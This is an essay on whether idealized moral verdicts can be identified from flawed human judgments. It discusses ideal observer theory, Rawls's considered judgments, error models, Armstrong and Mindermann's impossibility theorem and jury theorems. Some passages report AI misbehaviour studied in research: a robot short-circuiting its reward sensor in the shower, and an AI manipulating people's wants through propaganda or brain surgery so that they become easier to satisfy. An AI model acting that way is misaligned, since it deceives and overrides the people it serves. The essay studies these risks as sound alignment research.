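# Learning Idealized Moral Verdicts from Flawed Human Judgments: What the Data Can and Cannot Identify

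## What is being learned, from what evidence, and when is it identifiable?

Some moral philosophers hold that a moral judgment is correct if people would make it under specified better conditions, such as knowing the relevant facts, having no stake in the outcome and reasoning consistently. The judgment that a person or group would give on a case under those conditions is the *idealized verdict*. Nobody observes it. Researchers and machine-learning systems can only collect *actual judgments*, the verdicts real people give, which may reflect ignorance, fatigue or prejudice. The learning problem is to recover idealized verdicts from actual judgments. Whether this is possible depends on how the idealization is defined and how much one may assume about people's errors.

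Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, recount a transplant surgeon's story of waking at 3 a.m. to the news that a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose a recipient, no time to read the charts, and presumably some favourites among his patients. The two philosophers propose using AI to predict what people would say about such allocations if they were informed, rational and impartial. They argue that correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias imposes no outside standard, because people already cite these failings when they criticize one another's moral judgments. That seems right for the general list of failings, but it settles less in a particular dispute, where, as they also note, opponents accuse each other of the same failings.

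### The ideal observer

Roderick Firth gave the most demanding account in a 1952 article that analysed moral terms through the reactions of an ideal observer. On his analysis, calling an act wrong means saying that any such observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Ben-Moshe recalls in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth's observer is omniscient about the non-ethical facts and "omnipercipient", roughly, able to imagine all of them vividly, and that Firth wrote that any plausible description of the observer would be a partial description of God. The conditions cannot include getting moral questions right, since that would make the definition circular. The verdict is counterfactual because no such observer exists.

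Geoffrey Sayre-McCord objected that people cannot anticipate what an ideal observer would say, because the observer would take account of subtle, long-term effects on everyone, and people's estimates of its view would differ just as their estimates of those effects do. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, answers that people need only predict the observer's reactions. They can do this without sharing its viewpoint, just as they can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. The predictions must be reliable but need not be certain, and Kawall thinks they usually are reliable, because in most ordinary cases people can learn the relevant facts and consult moral exemplars. His example of an exemplar is Dorothy Day, co-founder of the Catholic Worker movement, who treated the suffering of the poor as important and showed no sign of treating bizarre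 facts, such as the motion of distant comets, as morally relevant.

This reply answers the demand for certainty, but it does not solve the harder part of the learning problem. Reliability depends on how often actual judgments match idealized ones, and Kawall supports his claim of reliability with further actual judgments, including the judgment that Day was a good person to imitate. People who share a blind spot will tend to choose exemplars who share it too.

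Adam Smith's eighteenth-century version uses a much more ordinary figure, the impartial spectator. This is an imagined bystander, well informed and unconnected to either party, whom people form an idea of by judging others and finding that others judge them. Ben-Moshe reads the account as having two stages. A societal spectator corrects misinformation and restrains self-interest, but may keep the society's biases. A universal spectator considers the interests and perspectives of everyone the act affects. In a slaveholding society the two give different verdicts, because slaveholders can weigh the interests of "all concerned" impartially while counting only other slaveholders. A learner that removed the effects of ignorance and self-interest from these people's judgments would recover the societal spectator's verdicts, and nothing in the cleaned data would show that a further correction was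 needed.

### Competent judges and considered judgments

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls defined a competent moral judge by four characteristics that actual people can have: normal intelligence, knowledge of ordinary facts and of the case at hand, reasonableness (which includes an effort to allow for one's own prejudices), and a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. He left out which verdicts or principles the judge accepts because he wanted to cite the agreement of competent judges as a ground for a principle, and the argument would have been circular if the definition already contained that principle. Any learner that gives some people's judgments more weight than others' likewise needs criteria for competence that do not depend on the verdicts those people give.

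Competent judges can still judge badly when they are frightened or hurried, or have a stake in the outcome, so Rawls also filtered their judgments. He called the ones that passed *considered judgments*.

| Condition on the judgment | Rawls's reason for it |
|---|---|
| The judge risks nothing by the verdict and stands to gain nothing immediate and personal | Fear and partiality obstruct justice |
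| The case is an actual conflict of interests, preferably ordinary and not especially difficult | People have had the opportunity to reflect on familiar problems |
| A careful inquiry into the facts came first, and all concerned had a fair chance to state their side | Without the relevant facts, only chance produces a just decision |
| The judge feels certain of it | Judgments that seem confused even to their makers repay study less |
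| Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way | Confidence is unreasonable where competent people disagree |
| The judge did not consciously apply an ethical principle | Judgments that a principle produced cannot honestly test that principle |

Requiring an actual conflict excludes all answers to invented vignettes. Those answers make up much of what researchers now collect in surveys.

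The judgments that pass the filter are all actual judgments. Idealization enters at the next step, which Rawls called explication. It consists of finding principles that would lead any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same considered judgments, case by case. The verdicts these principles yield on cases nobody has judged are counterfactual. So are the corrections they would make to existing judgments. Rawls allowed a principle to overturn some of the considered judgments that conflict with it, if the judges come to feel on reflection that they were mistaken. In his example, people blame others for traits that the others could not have changed even by choosing to, and withdraw the blame once someone points out that it conflicts with a rule against blaming people for such traits.

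The filter relies on a theory of how people err. Rawls expected individual predilections to cancel out once the principles covered many people's judgments on a wide variety of cases. That is reasonable for predilections that are in fact individual, but a prejudice shared by the whole class of competent judges passes the test of agreement and looks like stability. A principle can overturn such a prejudice, but only if someone formulates the right one and the other judges find it convincing.

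In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls developed the procedure into the method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts judgments and principles to each other until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a narrow equilibrium fits principles to a person's initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. To reach a wide equilibrium, the person considers every principle to which the judgments might plausibly conform, together with the arguments for and against each one and background theories from other fields, and may revise any judgment along the way. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach this state. If the idealized verdict is the one a person would hold in wide equilibrium, it is therefore counterfactual for everyone, however careful.

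Filtering judgments by confidence before fitting principles to them can change which principle fits best. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, imagines two principles, P and Q, each of which implies a judgment on the same ten cases. Someone holds all ten of the judgments that P implies, though with little confidence, and one of those that Q implies, with complete confidence. Rawls's requirement of confidence leaves only that one judgment, so Q fits better. Without the requirement, P fits better in nine of the ten cases, and Knight concludes that the requirement should be dropped. Discarding unconfident judgments from a learner's data makes sense only if people are more often wrong when they are less confident, which the discarded judgments cannot confirm.

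Philosophers also disagree about how far people's current judgments determine the equilibrium. Michael DePaul distinguished a conservative version of the method, in which a person's initial judgments and degrees of commitment settle the outcome, from a radical one that permits any revision reflection leads to. He remarked that on the conservative version, a machine could perhaps do all the remaining work. Knight sides with the radical version and lets experience count as well as argument. For example, a film about the lives of black working-class women can rightly correct the moral outlook of a white middle-class man. On that view, the target depends on experiences people have not had, and possibly on the order in which they have them, so a complete record of their present judgments may not contain it.

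### Full information and ideal advisers

Another family of accounts replaces the outside observer with an improved version of the person concerned. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* gives the general form, on which something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would take certain attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. The procedure might supply all relevant information, make the facts vivid, remove biases or restore consistency. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but would stop caring in this way if he learned that the puppy is a non-conscious robot. In another, Giovanni thinks that one may not let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that one may buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.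 He cannot consistently hold all three opinions, so the idealized Giovanni gives one up, but Giovanni's present answers may not reveal which one.

In the ideal-adviser variant, the verdict is what the improved self would want the actual person to do in the actual situation. Carlsmith's case of Ernesto is an example. Ernesto will die unless he cuts off his hand, which is trapped under a boulder. He does not want to do it, but if he could step back and reflect dispassionately, he would want himself to.

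Correcting Alfred's factual mistake is straightforward because his aim stays the same. Most of the other corrections change what the person ultimately cares about, so it is hard to say which are improvements. Carlsmith contrasts judging value with judging the time of day, where the ideal judge is whoever gets the time right. On these accounts, there is no independent truth about value for the procedure to track. He imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist's idealized values then depend on whether the idealization includes reading it. Taken literally, full information would require something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and a person with such a brain might have attitudes that his original self could not understand.

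The choice of procedure is therefore a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a value and what counts as an error. Observed behaviour cannot supply this assumption, so it comes before any question about data. Two researchers who idealize differently are estimating different quantities, and a method that estimates one perfectly may estimate the other poorly.

### When the idealized verdict is only evidence

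Kawall says explicitly that, on the theories he defends, acts are right because the ideal observer would approve of them, and that the observer does not detect a rightness that was already there. Carlsmith's "and because" expresses the same view. A moral realist, who holds that moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes, can accept the whole description of the observer's knowledge and impartiality and still deny that the observer's approval makes acts right. Ben-Moshe notes that, for the realist, the responses of people under good conditions may be evidence of what is right without making it right.

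The realist therefore faces one gap between actual judgments and idealized verdicts, and a second between idealized verdicts and the moral facts. Closing the first would not settle whether informed and impartial people are right. Rawls's 1951 method is compatible with this realist reading. He called explication a heuristic device for finding reasonable principles, described considered judgments as those most likely to be correct, and said it didn't matter to his method whether they were caused by intuitions of moral properties or by emotional attitudes with social origins. The analysis of identification below concerns the first gap, which both realists and their opponents have to close.

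### The error model

Let *x* be a case, described fully enough for someone to judge it. Let *v(x)* be its idealized verdict, with the value 1 if the act is wrong and 0 if it is not, and let *y(x)* be the actual judgment of a person on the same case, coded in the same way. An *error model* links them. It states, for each case and each kind of judge, the probability of every actual judgment given the idealized verdict:

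P(*y* | *v*, *x*, judge).

*Noise* is error that varies unpredictably between people or occasions and has no consistent direction, like the effect of a bad night's sleep. *Bias* is error with a consistent direction on some class of cases, as when a surgeon favours patients he likes. A *shared bias* is one that most or all judges have, so their agreement does not reveal it.

Suppose 90 per cent of people condemn some act. The act might be wrong and 10 per cent of people miss it, or it might be permissible and 90 per cent of people share a prejudice against it. Both explanations imply the same percentage. Most readers will think the prejudice less likely, often with good reason, but they are relying on beliefs about people and the act that they did not get from the percentage.

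### Identification

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the full distribution of the observable data and the assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. The quantity is *partially identified* if they narrow its possible values but leave more than one. Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they predict exactly the same distribution of observable data.

A simple case with three unknowns shows how these definitions apply. Take a large collection of cases and let *p* be the share that people judge wrong. Let *s* be the true share, meaning the share whose idealized verdict is "wrong". People make two kinds of mistake. They fail to condemn a fraction *m* of the acts that are wrong (missed wrongs), and they condemn a fraction *f* of the acts that are not (false accusations). The condemned cases then consist of the wrongs that people caught and the innocent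 acts that they condemned by mistake:

*p* = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*.

Solving for the true share gives

*s* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*),

as long as *m* and *f* do not add up to 1. Now suppose that people judge 60 per cent of the cases wrong, so that *p* = 0.6. The following three error models fit that figure perfectly.

| Missed wrongs, *m* | False accusations, *f* | True share of wrong acts, *s* | Chance that an act judged wrong is wrong | Chance that an act judged permissible is wrong |
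|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

The share of acts that people condemn is not enough to determine three unknowns: the share that are actually wrong, the rate at which people overlook wrong acts, and the rate at which they condemn innocent ones. Suppose people condemn 60% of acts. If they make no mistakes, 60% of the acts are wrong. If they overlook 20% of wrong acts and condemn 40% of innocent ones, 50% are wrong, and a third of their condemnations fall on innocent acts. If they never condemn an innocent act but overlook 40% of wrong ones, every act is wrong, including those they judge permissible.

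More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between the three rows of the table, because each implies that *p* is exactly 0.6. Increasing the sample from 100 independent judgments to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the observed share from about 0.05 to about 0.005, which solves the estimation problem of having too few data. But a failure of identification remains even with an infinite sample, and only a further assumption or a different kind of evidence can resolve it.

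Some assumptions narrow down the true share more than others. If we assume that neither error rate exceeds 0.1, the true share must lie between 0.56 (no wrong acts missed, one in ten innocent acts condemned) and 0.67 (one in ten wrong acts missed, no innocent acts condemned). This is partial identification, and it may be enough for many purposes. If the limit on each rate is 0.2, the range widens to between 0.5 and 0.75. Knowing both rates exactly would identify the share completely, unless *m* and *f* add up to 1. In that case, people condemn wrong acts and innocent acts equally often, so their judgments carry no information about the true share.

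A weaker assumption, which seems almost undeniable, is that people condemn wrong acts more often than innocent ones, so *m* + *f* is less than 1. When *p* is 0.6, this assumption alone allows any true share from 0 to 1, but it does rule out inverted error models. Every error model has a mirror image in which every idealized verdict is reversed and people's errors account for the same observed judgments. The mirror image of the middle row also has a true share of 0.5 and an observed share of 0.6, but people miss 60 per cent of wrongs and condemn 80 per cent of innocent acts. Few would take this seriously as a description of humanity, because they already believe that people are not that bad at morality. An impossibility theorem about inferring values from behaviour shows that some belief of this kind is unavoidable.

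## Can judgments alone reveal the target if nothing is assumed about people's errors?

In 2015, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed a version of this question in which the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and thought it was still wide open. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the table alone does not determine what the person wants. Their argument is about actions and wants, but it applies to judgments and idealized verdicts with little change.

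### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann start from *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that infer what someone wants from what they do. In their model, a *reward function*, *R*, states how much the person values each action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. A *policy*, *π*, states which action the person takes in each situation. A *planner*, *h*, converts the reward function into the policy, and it contains all the person's intelligence, ignorance and bias:

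*h*(*R*) = *π*.

The learner has the person's complete policy and must infer the reward function. It can already predict every action, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof simply uses a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. A man who eats an apple every day may love apples, or he may hate them and be hopeless at avoiding them, or he may care only about stamps and have a planner that turns every desire into apple-eating. The theorem also states that any planner capable of producing the policy will produce it under some reward function. Complete knowledge of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function and places few restrictions on the planner.

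Three of the pairs that fit are especially easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

- The person wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and an *indifferent* planner produces the observed actions regardless.
- The person always does the best possible thing. The reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else, and a *greedy* planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
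- The person always does the worst possible thing. The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and an *anti-greedy* planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three pairs predict every action perfectly, and they disagree completely about what would be good for the person.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward changes no choice, so behaviour cannot reveal the scale of the rewards, but nobody needs to know the scale. More observation can remove some other ambiguities. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a learner could identify a fully rational person's reward function by designing a suitable sequence of tasks for them. The paper also cites Armstrong and Mindermann for the conclusion that the problem is impossible to solve in full generality.

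Economists face a similar difficulty when they estimate preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs about consequences and patience together. Researchers get further by treating one of these as known, for instance by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate. Moral judgments have the same ambiguity. A person who condemns a medical treatment may object to it on principle, or may falsely believe that it kills patients. The idealized verdict is the one reached after false beliefs are corrected, so it depends on which explanation is true.

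### The price of a wrong guess

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already worked out how badly an agent can do when it cannot tell true rewards from false ones. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They measure performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than the most it could have earned.

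Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Like the error models of the previous section, every hypothesis about these rewards has a mirror image, in which each reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes to keep the observed signal the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way under both. If it earns 70 over 100 steps under the original hypothesis, it earns 30 under the mirror. Suppose the best and worst possible totals under the original are 90 and 10. The agent's regret there is 90 − 70 = 20. Under the mirror, the best possible total is 100 − 10 = 90, so its regret is 90 − 30 = 60. The two regrets add up to 80 whatever the agent earns, so at least one of them must be 40 or more.

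Whatever an agent does, its worst-case regret is at least half the highest worst-case regret any agent could have. The robot can leave the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for baking cakes may be the corrupt one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same bound to an agent that serves a person whose planner it does not know.

A guarantee that covers every hypothesis is a strict standard, and an agent with some sensible beliefs about its sensors would expect to do much better. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption leaves no connection between the signal and the truth. They treat it as a reason to state how the two are related.

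### From rewards to moral verdicts

The argument applies to moral judgment with the idealized verdicts in place of the reward function, the actual judgments in place of the policy, and the error model in place of the planner. Any set of idealized verdicts then fits any record of judgments, because under some error model people would give those judgments whatever the idealized verdicts were. The table applies the three degenerate pairs to four cases, with invented but ordinary judgments.

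| Case | Actual judgment | Idealized verdict if people judge correctly | Idealized verdict if people judge exactly wrongly | Idealized verdict if nothing is wrong and people judge regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing a prisoner for amusement | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Cheating a friend out of money | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Breaking a lunch date to help an injured stranger | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
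| Eating meat from a factory farm | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |

There are 16 ways to assign "wrong" or "permissible" to four cases, and all 16 fit the judgments in the second column. A learner that would answer 70 out of 100 cases correctly if every human judgment were right would answer only 30 correctly if every one were wrong, so no method can guarantee correct answers on more than half the cases.

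A learner that reasons with probabilities does no better unless it starts with assumptions about errors. Suppose it gives each combination of verdicts and error model the same initial probability as its mirror image. Every observation then changes both probabilities by the same factor, so however much data the learner collects, it still assigns a 50 per cent probability to any given act being wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that the probability of a policy given a reward function is undefined until someone assigns probabilities to planners. They regard their result as an instance of David Hume's thesis that facts alone do not imply what ought to be the case.

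Nobody believes the column in which torture is permissible and helping the stranger is wrong, but the theorem still matters because each verdict can be reversed separately. A learner could keep the conventional verdict on torture and reverse only the one on factory farming. Some philosophers would say that this is the correct reading of the data, and the other three rows are not evidence against it.

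Armstrong and Mindermann also consider an AI system that manipulates people through advertising, propaganda or even brain surgery. People's behaviour afterwards fits two hypotheses equally well. They may still be rational and now want what they pursue, or they may want what they always wanted and the system has overridden them. A system that gives even a small probability to the new wants being genuine may have a reason to manipulate people, because it can instil wants that are very easy to satisfy. A system learning moral verdicts faces the same ambiguity after a successful propaganda campaign, when it has to decide whether the campaign corrected people's moral views or misled them.

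### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When several theories fit the same data, scientists can choose the simplest. Infinitely many curves pass through ten points on a straight line, but almost everyone would draw the line. A preference for simple hypotheses usually gets around results like the one above, which computer scientists call no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this preference does not help here. A reviewer of an earlier draft for the 2018 NIPS conference thought the impossibility result added little to that of Everitt and colleagues, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize the part about simplicity.

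They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Running any planner on a reward function it is paired with to fit the policy produces that policy, so the pair's joint description cannot be much shorter than a million bits. The degenerate pairs are barely longer than that. The greedy pair can be described by the program for the policy plus two short instructions, "reward whatever this program does" and "pick the action with the highest reward". If the instructions take 200 bits, the whole description takes 1,000,200 bits, and no other pair's description can be shorter by more than a tiny fraction of that length.

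In a talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which implies that every decision people make is the best available. The moral counterpart is the theory that people's moral judgments are never wrong. A learner that adopted this theory would return people's judgments unchanged as idealized verdicts. If the transplant surgeon woken at 3 a.m. chose a patient because he liked him, the learner would infer that liking a patient is a good reason to give him a kidney.

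Simplicity is also a poor guide to whether people judge correctly or exactly wrongly. Given any planner and reward function that fit the judgments, one can reverse the reward function and have the planner reverse it back, which adds only a few bits to the description. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity can't be used to distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative. This may be slightly too strong. Complexity is usually turned into probability by halving a hypothesis's probability for each additional bit, so a reversed pair that takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times less probable than the original. But those extra bits come from the programming language and have nothing to do with the people, so the learner would be just as confident that a community of sadists judged correctly.

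Other measures of simplicity are little better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length seems to penalize the greedy planner, which has to run the whole policy once for every available action. The indifferent planner avoids this extra running time because it never uses the reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy planner can avoid it too if it is allowed to read the reward function's code. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. A learner could meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the others, which can divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

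### Proof and conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity and that reversing a pair changes its complexity very little. Both proofs depend on the programming language, because program length does. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct planner and reward function, and every other pair takes millions of symbols. The proofs therefore cover only languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or negating a reward function. Standard programming languages seem to qualify, although computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Designing a language in which the right answer is short would not help a learner much, because the designer must already have a good idea of the right answer.

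Armstrong and Mindermann separately conjecture that the *reasonable* pair, the one that matches human judgments about what is rational, is more complex than the degenerate pairs. They describe their arguments for this as mostly qualitative.

One argument is that human irrationality is very detailed. In an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence estimates, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to contain the size of every such effect in every situation, whereas under the greedy pair there are no errors to measure. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as irrational. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about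 the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating values from mistakes and have not found one.

The argument from anchoring is weaker than it looks. It shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires the pair to be more complex than the shortest description of the policy. The policy is complex too, since it includes every effect of anchoring. If people's brains contain something like a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might consist of exactly those two parts. Each degenerate pair would then be slightly longer, because it would contain that program and some further instructions.

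Disagreement between cultures is better evidence. If cultures divide the same behaviour into values and mistakes differently, the behaviour does not determine the division, and specifying one division takes additional information. The NIPS reviewer complained that the draft assumed this extra complexity without justifying it, but found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. The conjecture seems likely to be true. If it is false, a preference for simplicity might favour the reasonable pair, but only by a small margin that depends on the choice of language.

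### Evidence beyond behaviour

The theorem is about behaviour, so asking people about their values does not get around it. Their answers are also behaviour, and a complete policy already includes how they would answer every question. If a woman says that her verdict on a case was biased, the learner gains one more actual judgment, and an error model can treat that judgment as the mistake.

Examining a person's internal reasoning is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a game of poker in which Alice holds a strong hand that Bob can beat only if he has a pair of tens. She calls instead of folding. She might want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, having inferred from his confident play that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but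 both lead her to call.

If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the question. If she wants money, the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants Bob, the code estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This works only if the names in the code mean what they appear to mean. The parts of a brain have no names, so someone has to decide which activity is an estimate and which is a desire.

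The same difficulty would arise for moral judgments. Suppose brain scans showed that a juror's verdicts depended on the defendant's accent. The scans would reveal a cause of the verdicts, but calling it a bias requires the premise that accents have no bearing on guilt, which nearly everyone accepts. Now suppose the scans showed people giving more weight to the suffering of their compatriots than to that of foreigners. Some philosophers would call this a bias and others would call it loyalty, and more detailed scans would not resolve their disagreement.

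### How people read one another's values

People do work out what others want, largely by watching them. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can do this even when the action fails. A man who keeps pushing a door marked "pull" obviously wants to get through it. The theorem allows that he wants to stay outside and is going about it incompetently, but no one would think of this.

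Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. People who succeed must therefore share normative assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity, including beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The computer model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built to match the human ability also needs such an assumption. It treats the people it observes as planners of limited ability who plan a little, act, and then plan again.

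Such assumptions feel like plain observation because people apply them effortlessly. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging irrationality to social skills, which seem simple to people but are very hard to write down as an algorithm.

Their reply explains why people's assessments of one another agree, but a shared assumption may still be false. In everyday life, people seem able to check their guesses about what others want. If you guess that a guest is thirsty and pour him some water, he drinks it and thanks you. But this check assumes that people who drink and say thank you are usually getting what they want. For moral verdicts, the shared assumption is probably that people are mostly right about ordinary cases and judge worse when they are angry, bribed or misinformed. That is plausible, and any learner will need something like it, but the members of a slaveholding society would have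 assumed the same about themselves.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient. A learner cannot avoid assumptions by inferring people's biases and wants together. Rohin Shah summarized the answer to that proposal as "Not without more assumptions" when he introduced Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument. Later attempts, such as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), make additional assumptions.

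Weak assumptions about people's errors may not be enough. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning, and assumes only that their average performance eventually approaches the best available. An observer can then infer which action the person prefers in each situation, but nothing general about how they rank the other actions. A moral learner would therefore know which option people finally consider best, but might not know whether choosing another option is a minor fault or an atrocity.

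### Accurate prediction and human mistakes

Christiano argues that the usual way of improving a model, making its predictions more accurate, cannot solve the problem, because a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces their mistakes too. A system that relies on such a model can imitate the person but cannot do better. Doing better requires an error model to identify which parts of the person's behaviour to discard, so he calls the error model "the main affair".

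Christiano also expects a good error model to be very hard to write. Researchers have mostly used simple models, in which people choose at random but tend towards the better options. Human decisions, he says, come from a complicated mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimizes, it is probably something like reproductive success, which few people would want a machine to pursue for them. Christiano thinks that describing all the ways people fall short of rationality is unlikely to be easier than describing their behaviour completely. It may well be harder, because only a description of behaviour can be tested against what people do.

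A system can be useful without solving this problem. Developers train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that this training can produce useful policies even though the comparisons only partially identify the underlying reward. Christiano likewise accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, which he contrasts with designing a city or setting good policies.

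Moral judgment probably has its own narrow domains, such as the ordinary conflicts that Rawls preferred, where it may be reasonable to treat errors as occasional slips. This is much less reasonable for questions about animals or future generations, because a whole society could be mistaken about them. An idealized verdict would also be most useful to people on those questions.

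## When do errors in moral judgment average out?

Rawls expected individual predilections to cancel out across many people's judgments. Whether they do depends on assumptions about error, but these are much weaker than a full account of human irrationality.

Suppose many people rate how wrong it is to break a promise to visit a sick friend, and the idealized rating is 5 on a scale where higher numbers are worse. One person is in a good mood and gives it a 4. Another, whose own friend has just let her down, gives it a 6. The average of many such ratings approaches 5 if the errors average to zero, so that harshness and leniency balance, and are independent, so that one person's error doesn't help predict another's. If each person's error has variance *s* (the average squared error), the average of *n* ratings has an error variance of *s*/*n*. Averaging 100 ratings therefore cuts the typical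 error to a tenth of that of a single rating, without anyone having to identify what influenced each judge.

### Majority verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict can't be slightly too harsh, so the condition is different. Each judge must be right more often than not. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this *jury theorem* in 1785. If judges are independent and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as judges are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judges to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. If the coin is biased towards error, more tosses make the majority more likely to be wrong.

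| Number of judges | Chance of a correct majority if each judge is right 60 per cent of the time | Chance of a correct majority if each judge is right 40 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A large group splits about 60 to 40 in either case, so the split does not reveal which column applies.

The judges must also be right more than half the time on wrong acts and on innocent acts separately. Suppose half of all acts are wrong, and people overlook 60 per cent of the wrong ones and condemn 10 per cent of the innocent ones. Each person then gives the right verdict 65 per cent of the time. But only 40 per cent of people condemn any given wrong act, so the majority of a large group will approve of every wrong act. A learner that knew both error rates could still find the right verdicts by classifying an act as wrong whenever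 more than a quarter of people condemned it, although estimating those rates without an answer key is a separate problem.

### Errors with a common cause

Judges can make the same mistake without influencing each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several common causes, including misleading evidence that everyone has seen, concepts that everyone has learned, and a hot or noisy room. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes but removes none of these causes. For moral judgments, upbringing is an obvious common cause.

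Let *r* be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The sum of *n* errors has variance *ns* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*, because each error contributes *s* and each ordered pair of different judges contributes *rs*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

*s*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

As *n* grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and the first stays constant. With *r* = 0.2, the variance never falls below *s*/5, the variance with five independent judges. The next table shows how many independent judges would be as accurate as a correlated group.

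| Correlation, *r* | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for estimates of any kind and called them "remarkably low".

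An error that shifts everyone's rating by the same amount adds nothing to their disagreement, so a researcher can easily miss it. Suppose 100 people rate one act, with *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.2. A researcher who used their disagreement to estimate the typical error of the average would get about 0.09, but the true figure is about 0.46, five times as large.

A shared error may cancel out over many cases if it varies unpredictably from case to case, but not if it is a constant bias. If everyone rates harms to foreigners 2 points too low, adding more judges only brings the average rating closer to a number that is 2 points too low.

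The jury theorem has the same weakness. Judges' errors may become independent once their common causes are held fixed, but each judge must then be right more than half the time under every combination of causes, including the misleading ones. Suppose each judge is right 70 per cent of the time on ordinary cases, which make up 80 per cent of the total, and 30 per cent of the time on the rest, where a common prejudice misleads people. A single judge is right 62 per cent of the time overall. The majority vote of a very large group is right on almost every ordinary case and wrong on almost every misleading one, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time.

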